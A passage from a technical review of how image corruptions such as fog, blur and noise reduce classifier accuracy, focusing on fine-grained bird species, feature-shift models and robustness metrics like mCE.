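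Some classifiers fail badly in light fog even though their classes differ in fine texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied several tasks in which a texture spread across the image distinguishes the classes. The tasks included classifying 14 classes of colorectal tissue under the microscope (77,000 images), 27 types of fabric (350,000) and 40 types of ground, such as grass and leaves (30,000), as well as telling AI-generated images from real ones. For comparison, they used CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects.

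For the main experiments, Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They tested the effect of removing some of the images' frequencies, which they call pruning. A discrete cosine transform turns each colour channel into a grid of wave strengths, with the lowest frequency in the top left corner and higher ones further right and down. They set one or more diagonals of this grid to zero, starting from that corner, and converted the result back into an image. They pruned the training and test images in the same way and trained a new network for each number of diagonals removed.

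Şirin and colleagues also measured which frequencies a trained network relied on, by removing one diagonal at a time from the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. On the texture tasks, networks trained on ordinary images relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, although other frequencies were more useful. In one run on the ground images, removing the four lowest diagonals before training raised accuracy on clean images from 69.3% to 77.3%. They call this reliance a low-frequency shortcut. The network learns a simple cue, such as shading or a camera effect, and makes less use of finer patterns that predict the class better.

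Fog alters those broad cues. At severity 1 it cut accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and pruning low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Gaussian blur at the same severity did little harm to the unpruned networks, because they hardly used the fine detail it removed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in light fog was almost the same as on clean images, which Şirin and colleagues attribute to a more even use of frequencies. Accuracy there dropped visibly at severities 2 and 3.

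Pruning only partly solved the problem. The pruned networks were still much less accurate in fog than on clean images, because fog also damages high frequencies to some extent and these networks depend on them more. Under blur, pruning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Tissue types, fabrics and ground surfaces are fine-grained only in a loose sense. The classes in each set belong to one broad category and differ in visual detail, but that detail repeats across the whole image. The two terns, by contrast, share the same parts and differ in a mark at one place. Telling real images from generated ones isn't fine-grained even in this loose sense. The comparison with CIFAR-10 also changes the image size, the number of classes and the kind of photograph, so it can't show that similar classes make a network more sensitive to fog.

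The study shows that a network may ignore the detail that best separates its classes. A tern classifier could ignore the mark on the head that separates two species if most training photographs showed one species against bright sand and the other against dark water. Fog could then cause errors even if the mark were still visible. Şirin and colleagues found some support for this with photographs of 60 kinds of object, such as rabbits and flowers. When the test photographs showed the objects in surroundings absent from training, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 8%.

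The effect may be smaller on most bird classifiers, because they start from a pretrained network. With frozen features from DINOv2, pruning improved accuracy on the ground images by at most 1.5% when they were uncorrupted and 4% when they were corrupted. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, relied heavily on low frequencies and lost accuracy sharply when Şirin and colleagues removed them.

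Training a network to ignore the frequencies that a corruption changes can lower its accuracy. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), training on noisy images makes networks rely less on high frequencies, which improves robustness to noise and blur but considerably reduces accuracy on clean images. For the terns, the high frequencies include the mark on the head. Frequency strengths alone also don't capture what fog, a low-frequency corruption, does to an image. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a normally trained network.

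### When the evidence is gone

A corruption may remove the only visible difference between two tern species, even if the label is still correct. Part of the loss in accuracy then comes from missing information, which no classifier can recover. The margin argument applies only to images that still show the difference.

The best accuracy that any classifier could achieve on corrupted images $x'$ is

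$$a^* = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_k P(k \mid x')\right],$$

where $P(k \mid x')$ is the probability that the correct class is $k$, given everything visible in the image. Suppose that two tern species are equally common and that a corruption erases the only difference between them in a share $q$ of the photographs. On those images the best strategy is to guess, which is right half the time. If the other images remain unambiguous, the ceiling is

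$$a^* = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.4$, the accuracy ceiling is 80%. A classifier that scores 70% makes 30 errors per 100 images, of which 20 are unavoidable on average. If ten species become indistinguishable instead of two, the ceiling falls to 64%. At the same severity, hardly any image of a fire engine would lose all the evidence that separates it from a tabby cat. The robustness gap can therefore be larger for similar classes even if the classifier uses every image as well as possible.

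Nobody knows $P(k \mid x')$ for real photographs, so the ceiling has to be estimated. The accuracy of any classifier on a large enough test set gives a lower bound, and training on the corruption is a good way to raise it. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, did this for ImageNet with VGG-16. Top-5 accuracy was 90.9% on sharp images and 61.0% under strong defocus blur. Further training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images raised accuracy under the same blur to 87.9%, so about nine tenths of the loss was avoidable.

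That result doesn't apply to the terns. A network that can't tell a common tern from a Forster's tern can include both among its five answers, so the top-five score doesn't show the loss that matters here. To test similar species, the experiment would have to count only the network's first choice.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach with six artificial distortions and 16 broad classes. Training a large vision transformer on the distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on images rebuilt as mosaics, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images partly covered by stickers. Much of the evidence for the broad class had therefore survived the distortions. But "bird" is a single class in this test, so the results don't show whether the evidence for a species survived.

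Networks can learn to use the cues that remain in corrupted images without training on the test corruptions. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human vision gave roughly twice the accuracy of ordinary networks under severe noise, blur and weather effects.

### What people can still recognize

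Human performance gives another lower bound on how much usable evidence remains in a corrupted image. Early comparisons suggested that networks missed much of the evidence that people could use. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the average accuracy of several networks fell below 20% at a noise level where people could still recognize the images easily.

The human experiment closest to fine-grained classification used ten dog breeds. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online and had them study 25 example photographs of each breed, which they could look at again at any time. The participants then classified blurred and noisy photographs, starting with the most distorted version and seeing a milder one only after a mistake. On clean photographs, their average accuracy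 was 92.9%, about the same as the networks'.

People did much better than three standard networks on blurred and noisy photographs, even after Dodge and Karam had trained the networks further on the same kind of corruption. The images must therefore have contained evidence that the networks failed to use. Human accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern. One limitation is that the dog breeds included the dalmatian, the pekinese and the golden retriever, which differ in far more than one small mark. The networks also had only 250 training photographs of these breeds, although they had already learned from all of ImageNet.

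Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured how human accuracy falls as corruption increases, using answers from 7,718 people on 14 corruptions. They rated the strength of each corruption by how much visual information the image had lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. No network matched people over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur, but three networks beat people on Gaussian noise once the loss exceeded 0.85.

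Human difficulty can also put different corruptions on one scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied a logit transformation to human accuracy, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. They then calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the average transformed accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. A more negative value means a harder condition. The 65 conditions, each one level of one distortion, fell into four groups of increasing difficulty. In the hardest group people were no better than chance, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that little or no recognizable information remained.

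Human accuracy on corrupted images is evidence of what the images still contain, but human failure doesn't prove that the information is gone. Li and colleagues found that the best networks matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions they tested, and Yin and colleagues' networks classified images from detail that people could barely see.

The turning point also depends on how similar the classes are. Shen et al. and Xu et al. used 16 broad classes. People would presumably start guessing at a much lower severity when choosing between two tern species than when choosing between a bird and a boat.

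### Photographs that every model gets wrong

Even without added corruption, some bird photographs defeat every strong classifier. Anderson and colleagues trained six kinds of network five times each and counted how many of the 30 classified each test image correctly. If $p_{ik}$ is the prediction of network $k$ for image $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label, the count is

$$o_i = \sum_{k=1}^{30} \mathbf{1}[p_{ik} = y_i],$$

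where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Most CUB images were easy for all the networks, but a smaller set, which Anderson and colleagues call elusive, had a count of zero. One of them shows a pomarine jaeger, a seabird.

Anderson and colleagues list blur, poor lighting and low contrast among the possible causes of elusive images, but they did not measure these factors. Other possible causes are unusual poses, similar species and wrong labels. A bird's size in the frame did not correlate with difficulty on CUB. They also built iCub, a harder test set of 16,876 other photographs of the same 200 species, in which the birds are often small in the frame. There, smaller birds were harder to classify. That fits the loss of fine cues, since a small bird has fewer pixels for each mark.

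Repeating the count on corrupted copies of CUB would show which images become elusive, meaning that every network misclassifies them, as severity increases. But subtracting their share from 100% would not give a reliable ceiling on accuracy. If corruption removes the mark that distinguishes two tern species and 30 networks guess independently between them, the chance that all 30 are wrong is about one in a billion, so the image would look solvable even though the evidence is gone. Networks trained on the same photographs could also share a preference and label every ambiguous bird a common tern. Every ambiguous Forster's tern would then be elusive and every ambiguous common tern easy, although neither image contains the evidence needed to tell them apart. A more informative test would be whether the networks, taken together, still separate the two species better than chance.

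Expert birdwatchers could help sort the remaining cases, but none of these experiments tested them on corrupted photographs of similar species. Dodge and Karam's participants spent a median of 11 minutes with the training examples, and Shen and colleagues showed each image for a fifth of a second. A novice who confuses two blurred terns may not know which mark to look for. *Are All Types of Expertise Created Equal?* tested car experts on filtered images, but their results can't show how much blur it takes to hide the mark on a tern.

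A suitable experiment would recruit people who identify the clean CUB photographs almost perfectly and give them unlimited time. It would show each photograph at the highest severity first, as Dodge and Karam did, so that nobody could rely on having seen a clearer version. It would also run the same test on classifiers trained on the same corruptions. If both the experts and the classifiers did no better than chance on a pair of species, the corruption would probably have removed the cues that distinguish them, although a better classifier might still find one they all missed.

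## How corruptions move features

Fog might shift the features of every photograph by the same vector, or it might shift each photograph's features differently. It might also draw all the features closer together. These changes can affect accuracy very differently even when the average shift is the same length, and some are much easier to undo than others.

### Offset, spread and contraction

Let $z_i$ be the features of clean image $i$, $z_i'$ the features of its corrupted version, and $m$ the average of all the $z_i$. A simple model of one corruption at one severity is

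$$z_i' = m + o + \gamma\,(z_i - m) + e_i.$$

The vector $o$ is the *common offset*, which is the same for every image. The vector $e_i$ varies between images and averages to zero. Its standard deviation along a given direction, $\tau$, is the *spread*. The number $\gamma$ sets the *contraction*. There is no contraction at $\gamma = 1$, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ every image's features move halfway towards the average.

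The two-class model from earlier shows how each change affects a close pair of classes ($D = 2$) and a distant pair ($D = 6$). The features of each class again have a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary stays halfway between the clean centres.

| Change | Formula for $z_i'$ | Error at $D = 2$ | Error at $D = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $z_i$ | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Offset of 2 towards one class | $z_i + o$ | 42.1% | 7.9% |
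| Spread, $\tau = 0.7$ | $z_i + e_i$ | 20.6% | 0.7% |
| Contraction, $\gamma = 0.5$ | $m + \gamma(z_i - m)$ | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Contraction and spread | $m + \gamma(z_i - m) + e_i$ | 28.1% | 4.1% |

An offset causes one-sided errors. In the close pair, the classifier mislabels 84% of one class and only 0.1% of the other, so it might call most common terns Forster's terns but almost never the reverse. Subtracting $o$ from every image's features restores the clean accuracy exactly. Estimating $o$ requires no labels, only the average features of clean images and of enough images with the same corruption.

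Spread causes errors in both directions, and nobody can subtract $e_i$ without knowing the clean original. Moving the boundary doesn't help either, because it is already in the best place, halfway between the centres.

Contraction shrinks the distance between two class centres and the scatter within each class by the same factor. If the two classes tie at $m$, the winning class's lead also shrinks by that factor and the prediction stays the same. If the classifier favours one class at $m$, images drift towards that class, and those with the narrowest leads change class first. Contraction is dangerous when combined with spread, because a spread of $\tau$ then does as much harm as a spread of $\tau/\gamma$ would alone. In the table, contraction by half makes a spread of 0.7 as harmful as one of 1.4.

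### How much of the shift images share

In *Robust Feature Rectification of Pretrained Vision Models for Object Recognition*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to "feature drifting", in which a degradation pushes an image's features across the decision boundary. In their example, a network recognizes a sharp photograph of a cheetah but labels the blurred version "shower curtain".

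Their remedy, ROFER, is a module that corrects the features of a frozen network just after its first pooling layer. It estimates the type and strength of the degradation from the features, then uses that estimate to move the features back towards their clean values. A single module handled Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and low contrast, including at strengths it was not trained on. On images with several degradations at once, it raised a pretrained network's accuracy by 10% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet, whereas an earlier de-drifting module lowered accuracy.

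ROFER's success suggests that much of the drift can be predicted from the corrupted features. It doesn't show that the offset is the same for every image, because ROFER's correction is nonlinear and depends on the image.

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, measured the offset directly. They gave a vision transformer 50,000 ImageNet pictures with and without severe Gaussian noise, and split each image's feature shift into a part shared by all images, a part shared by its class and a remainder. They compared the noisy features with the clean ones by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The average similarity was −0.44 before any correction. It rose to 0.51 when they subtracted the part shared by all images, and to 0.64 when they also subtracted the class part.

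NEO subtracts a running average of the test features. This works without clean images because the clean average is close to zero in these networks. On ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2% after 64 images. An average taken from images of one class also improved accuracy on the other 999, so classes must share much of the offset that corruption adds to the features. A shared offset would also explain why noisy images had only noisy nearest neighbours in the Robust-GCD experiment.

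Accuracy improves much less than cosine similarity, possibly because much of the offset runs parallel to the class boundaries. *Beyond Domain Alignment* (2026) notes that the effect of a correction, like that of a shift, depends on its direction.

The shift that remains after NEO's correction looks like a mixture of contraction and spread. Contraction pulls each class centre towards the overall average, so it would appear in the class part of the shift. Suppose every clean image sits exactly at its class centre, and noise moves the centre towards the origin and adds a random vector at right angles to that movement. The similarities of 0.51 and 0.64 then imply that the centres keep about 71% of their distance from the origin, and that the random vector is about 1.2 times as long as the original distance.

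These values also imply that subtracting the class part should make the difference in length between noisy and clean features about 1.4 times as large. Murphy and colleagues were surprised to find that it did grow, from 3.65 to 5.47, or 1.5 times. The agreement is only suggestive, since real clean features scatter around their centres. A random vector of that length needn't ruin the classifier, because little of it is likely to point towards any one boundary.

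Corruption can change the scale of features in convolutional networks too. Many of these networks have batch normalization layers, which standardize each internal signal using a mean and a variance stored during training. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposed re-estimating the mean and variance from corrupted images, which corrects for both an offset and a change of scale.

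The shift a corruption causes is much less consistent across images at the level of tokens, the vectors that a transformer computes for small patches of an image. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that variation between tokens of the same image accounted for most of the shift, and that the shifts had no common direction to subtract. Many classifiers use a single vector for the whole image, often an average over its tokens, and averaging cancels part of this variation.

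Averaged features are still vulnerable to corruption. The accuracy of a linear probe trained on them to recognize only five types of scene fell from 94.5% to 57.6% under corruption. Averaging could also dilute the signal that helps identify a tern, because the mark on its head may affect only a few tokens.

### Variance collapse in CLIP

The clearest evidence for contraction comes from CLIP, which scales every image's feature vector to length 1 and compares it with a text vector for each class name. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how far apart its image features lie, both between and within classes. With $C$ classes, $\bar z_c$ the average features of class $c$ and $\bar z$ the overall average, the two variances are

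$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c - \bar z\|^2, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\operatorname*{mean}_{i \in c}\|z_i - \bar z_c\|^2.$$

Feature variance between classes and within them fell steadily as severity rose, for all fifteen corruption types. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse. Across 76 test conditions on CIFAR-100 images, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the variance between classes and 0.86 with the variance within them. These correlations don't show that the drop in variance causes errors, because higher severity could lower both variance and accuracy.

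Bao and colleagues also proved that an offset can produce the collapse. In their model, two equally common classes differ by a fixed signal of squared length $a$, and variation unrelated to the class, such as the background, contributes $b$. A corruption of severity $s$ adds a common offset of squared length $s^2q$ and random noise of squared length $s^2n$, each in its own dimensions. After scaling to length 1,

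$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{a}{a + b + s^2(q+n)}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{b + s^2 n}{a + b + s^2(q+n)}.$$

The offset lengthens every vector before the scaling, so the scaling then shrinks everything else to make room for it. But $q$ cancels out of the ratio of the two variances:

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{within}}} = \frac{a}{b + s^2 n}.$$

For example, let $a = 4$ and $b = 12$. The clean variances are then 0.25 and 0.75. An offset with $s^2q = 16$ halves them to 0.125 and 0.375, which leaves their ratio at 1/3. Adding noise with $s^2n = 12$ lowers the first to 0.09 and raises the second to 0.55, which cuts the ratio to 1/6. The noise would halve the ratio both for two kinds of tern and for a tern and a fire engine, but the two terns start from a lower ratio because their $a$ is smaller.

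Contraction in CLIP may therefore be partly a side effect of a common offset, and the falling variances alone don't show how much harm the corruption does. Increasing the variance between classes is a more informative test. Mint does this during testing by adjusting the network's normalization weights, using the classifier's own predictions in place of labels. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 44.1% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and from 39.6% to 47.0% on ImageNet-C, but Mint also adjusts the text vectors, so the increased variance may not explain the whole gain. The classifier's predictions would also be a poor guide for two terns that it can hardly tell apart.

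*Uniformity First* (2025) also found signs that CLIP's image features contract under corruption. The features covered a broader range under the brightness corruption, which harms CLIP relatively little, than under the other ImageNet-C corruptions plotted in the paper.

*Feature Collapse Under Corruption* (ICML 2026) uses "collapse" in a different sense. It reports that corruptions often push a network's features into a high-entropy state, so predictions depend on a few fragile features. It also reports that fine-tuning on clean images together with generated high-entropy samples improved robustness in convolutional networks and transformers.

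Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread out, and contraction can raise or lower it depending on which distribution is measured. Contraction narrows the gaps between class scores, which makes the predicted class probabilities more even and raises their entropy. But it also draws the features into a smaller region, which lowers the entropy of their positions. High entropy is therefore neither the same as variance collapse nor evidence against it.

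### Classes that break into fragments

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that features draw together. Athreya and Rosen fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and examined its last encoder layer on 200 test images, 20 from each class. They linked any two images whose features were closer than a threshold and treated each connected group as a component. *Global purity* is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their component. *Per-class purity* is the share of a class's images that fall in its largest component, averaged over the classes.

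| Images (corruptions at severity 5) | Accuracy | Components | Global purity | Per-class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression | 80.0% | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Athreya and Rosen concluded that corruption shatters classes instead of merging them. The high global purity is weak evidence against merging, because small components are pure almost automatically. A component with one image has a purity of 1, and 128 components among 200 images guarantee a global purity of at least 0.64. Under the strongest noise, the largest component of each class held about 7 of the class's 20 images. That leaves roughly 126 images for the other 118 components, so most of them must be single images. Spread would have this effect, since it moves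 images of the same class apart.

The choice of threshold also favours fragments. HOLE uses the true labels to look for the threshold that maximises 0.7 × global purity + 0.3 × per-class purity (for classes of equal size). The shattered result under strong noise scores 0.78, whereas the ten classes merged neatly into five pairs would score only 0.65. When classes start to overlap, the rule can therefore pick a lower threshold that keeps them apart but breaks them into fragments.

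Other results in the same study do show classes merging. In a separate test with milder Gaussian noise, classes joined at lower thresholds than on clean images. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, cats began to overlap with dogs and automobiles with trucks. This weakly suggests that similar classes merge first, although classes that are separate in the full feature space can overlap in a two-dimensional plot.

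Variance collapse and fragmentation can happen together, because variance measures absolute distances while HOLE's components depend on relative ones. If contraction halves every distance, halving the threshold gives the same components. In the last row of the first table, contraction with spread at $D = 6$ moves the class centres from 6 apart to 3 apart and reduces the scatter from 1 to 0.86, so variance shrinks both between and within classes. But the distance between centres drops from 6 times the scatter to 3.5 times, so each class is looser relative to the gap between classes. The studies also used different networks, and Bao and colleagues tested CLIP without training it on the CIFAR classes.

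### Equal shifts on birds and on ImageNet

Most of this evidence comes from broad classes. Athreya and Rosen used only CIFAR-10 images. Mint and NEO were tested on CIFAR and versions of ImageNet, without separate results for ImageNet's dog breeds. The abstract of *Feature Collapse Under Corruption* mentions no fine-grained dataset. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained ROFER on CUB-200-2011 but tested it on Tiny-ImageNet.

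Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured feature shifts on images of bird species. They studied three classifiers that share a frozen CLIP encoder. Each uses the encoder's features to score a set of concepts, and a linear last layer combines the scores into a prediction. Averaged over ten corruptions at the highest severity, the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted features was 0.73 on CUB, the bird dataset, and 0.72 on ImageNet. The shifts were about equally large by this measure, but accuracy fell further on CUB.

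| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Points lost | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 70% | 27% | 43 | 76% | 16% | 60 |
| Label-free CBM | 75% | 35% | 40 | 75% | 23% | 52 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72% | 32% | 40 | 78% | 29% | 49 |

Accuracy fell 9 to 17 points more on the CUB birds than on ImageNet, even though clean accuracy on the birds was at least as high. The margin argument predicts this pattern. CUB's smaller number of training images per class might also explain it, but the number of classes can't, because ImageNet has five times as many.

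Cosine similarity is also a crude measure of the shift. It can stay high when features share a large common component, even if the part that separates the classes changes completely. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but a classifier that uses only the sign of the second number would put them in different classes. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the shift pointed from one species towards another.

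Even a small shift in a feature can matter when that feature varies little between clean images. In one ImageNet photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, random missing pixels lowered the score of the leading concept from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The standard deviation of that score across clean images is about 0.00003, so it fell by nearly three standard deviations, and the prediction changed to American egret.

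Some concepts moved two to three times as far as most others under corruption. Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable ones and retrained the last layer on clean images. At medium severity, this raised accuracy by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB and 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet. It lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.6 points. The gain came from which concepts they kept, since keeping a random set of the same size never helped.

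## Telling fragility apart from difficulty

Suppose that fog lowers a bird classifier's accuracy from 60% to 36%, and lowers the accuracy of a classifier of everyday objects from 90% to 63%. The bird classifier is less accurate in fog, but it was also less accurate in clear weather. It lost fewer percentage points (24 compared with 27) but a larger share of its original accuracy (40% compared with 30%), so which classifier is more fragile depends on how we measure the loss. It is harder to tell whether similarity between the classes caused the difference, because birds and everyday objects differ in many other ways.

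### Measuring the loss

Let $A$ be a classifier's clean accuracy and $A'$ its accuracy on corrupted versions of the same images, averaged over corruption types and severities. The robustness gap is $A - A'$, and the *share retained* is $A'/A$. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) uses the share retained to compare 326 ImageNet classifiers. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images, uses the share lost, $1 - A'/A$.

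The mean corruption error counts errors instead. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let the superscript "Alex" mark the same rate for AlexNet. The corruption error for one type of corruption is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{Alex}}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the fifteen types, usually multiplied by 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. The choice of AlexNet is arbitrary. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline that is always wrong, which turns the mCE into a plain average error rate.

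A classifier can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative form therefore subtracts the clean error rate from every term:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{Alex}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{Alex}}\right)}.$$

Relative mCE is the average, across corruptions, of a classifier's robustness gap divided by AlexNet's gap on the same corruption. The division gives extra weight to mild corruptions. AlexNet loses 13 points of accuracy to brightness and 45 to Gaussian noise, so each point a classifier loses to brightness raises its relative mCE about 3.5 times as much as a point lost to noise.

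These measures can lead to different conclusions about two classifiers, even on the same images. Hendrycks and Dietterich report enough error rates for each corruption to calculate every measure for AlexNet and ResNet-50.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 21.1% | 39.0% | ResNet-50 |
| Robustness gap | 35.4 points | 37.1 points | AlexNet |
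| Share retained | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 | ResNet-50 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 | AlexNet |

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the relative mCE to conclude that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The share of clean accuracy retained under corruption would have suggested clear progress.

### Two datasets and one baseline

The disagreement gets worse when the datasets also differ. For example, suppose that alongside the invented classifiers from the start of the section, we retrain AlexNet on each dataset, and that fog raises its error rate from 20% to 46% on everyday objects and from 60% to 90% on birds.

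| Measure | Everyday objects | Birds | More fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean to fog | 90% to 63% | 60% to 36% | |
| Robustness gap | 27 points | 24 points | Everyday objects |
| Share retained | 70% | 60% | Birds |
| Growth in errors | 3.7 times | 1.6 times | Everyday objects |
| Corruption error, AlexNet on ImageNet | 45 | 78 | Birds |
| Corruption error, AlexNet retrained | 80 | 71 | Everyday objects |
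| Relative corruption error, AlexNet retrained | 104 | 80 | Everyday objects |

The corruption error labelled "AlexNet on ImageNet" divides by AlexNet's error rate in ImageNet-C fog, 81.9%, for both datasets. That rate was measured on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can't correct for how hard fog makes these birds or objects to classify. Dividing by it only rescales the raw error rates, and the birds come out worse because their error rate was already higher.

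Retraining AlexNet fixes that problem, but the corruption error then measures how a classifier compares with AlexNet on the same dataset. This is useful for choosing between bird classifiers, but not much use for finding out whether birds are harder to recognize in fog than everyday objects. If similar classes make every network fragile, they make AlexNet fragile too, so dividing by its errors cancels part of the effect we want to measure.

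For comparisons between datasets, the gap and the share retained are easier to interpret. When the two clean accuracies are equal, both agree with the growth in errors, because all three measures then depend only on accuracy under corruption. In the earlier comparison of CUB with ImageNet, the label-free concept model had about the same clean accuracy on both datasets, and it was more fragile on birds by all three measures.

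### What else differs between birds and everyday objects

Even when clean accuracy is equal, a larger loss on birds could have causes other than how alike the classes look. One is the number of classes, since more classes create more boundaries that a feature shift can cross. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) reports larger drops on tissue-classification tasks with many classes than on those with two or a few. However, those drops occurred under adversarial attacks rather than common corruptions, and tasks with more tissue types may also have more similar types.

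The number of classes also sets the accuracy of guessing. A classifier that chooses between two equally common classes can hardly fall below 50%, so it can seem to retain more of its accuracy than one that chooses among 200. Rescaling accuracy $A$ to $(A - g)/(1 - g)$, where $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, partly corrects for this.

Image size can distort the comparison in either direction. Shrinking a noisy photograph to half its width averages four pixels into one, which cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that ResNet-50 networks with smaller inputs were more accurate under Gaussian noise in experiments on five datasets. Blur has to be scaled with the image. If its standard deviation is 4 pixels on a photograph 800 pixels wide, it is 1 pixel after the photograph shrinks to 200. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models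 in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) makes this correction when comparing blur applied before and after shrinking. Without this correction, "severity 3" could mean a much stronger blur on CIFAR images than on photographs of birds.

Fine-grained datasets are usually small, which may reduce robustness as well as clean accuracy. Hesse and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with versions trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. The average share retained rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for transformers and from 0.67 to 0.71 for convolutional networks, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues' survey found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the amount of training data. More data may help, but these results do not show how much robustness a bird classifier loses by having few photographs per species.

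Most bird classifiers also reuse features from a pretrained network, and how they were adapted may matter. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, networks pretrained without labels retained 0.73 of their accuracy after full fine-tuning, against 0.67 for ordinary supervised networks. When only the last layer was trained on labels, they retained 0.61, against 0.66 for the matching supervised networks. Neither difference was statistically significant. Training recipes had a much larger effect. Recipes A1, A2 and A3 kept clean accuracy within a point of the standard recipe's 0.79 but cut the share retained from 0.50 to between 0.04 and 0.06. Even a fraction of that drop would exceed most plausible differences between birds and everyday objects, so comparing two classifiers with different training is weak evidence about the effect of class similarity.

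### Scoring each prediction twice

A cleaner design uses one classifier and one set of photographs. The classifier names a species for each photograph, clean and corrupted, and we score each answer twice. The fine score counts an answer as correct only if the species is right. The broad score also counts any other species in the same group, such as another sparrow for a song sparrow. Image size, training data, pretraining and corruption are then the same for both scores.

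For example, suppose that a corruption raises the number of errors from 20 to 50 per 100 photographs.

| Errors per 100 photographs | Clean | Corrupted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the correct group | 17 | 38 | 21 |
| Outside the correct group | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Species accuracy falls by 30 points, from 80% to 50%, while group accuracy falls by 9 points, from 97% to 88%. So 21 of the 30 points lost are due to more confusions between similar classes within the correct group.

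These are net figures. A few photographs may have been misclassified when clean and classified correctly when corrupted, and others may have moved from an error inside the group to one outside it. Because every corrupted photograph has a clean original, we can count these changes directly. Doing this for photographs that were classified correctly when clean shows which correct answers the corruption turned into errors.

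In the example, errors outside the group quadrupled while errors inside it only a little more than doubled, so the share of errors inside the group fell from 85% to 76%. This drop doesn't show that similar classes are robust, because the share tends to fall whenever a classifier gets worse. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) examined many classifiers on photographs chosen for being hard to recognize and found that the share of errors due to fine-grained confusion rose linearly with accuracy. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes of other kinds, so most of those left are subtle.

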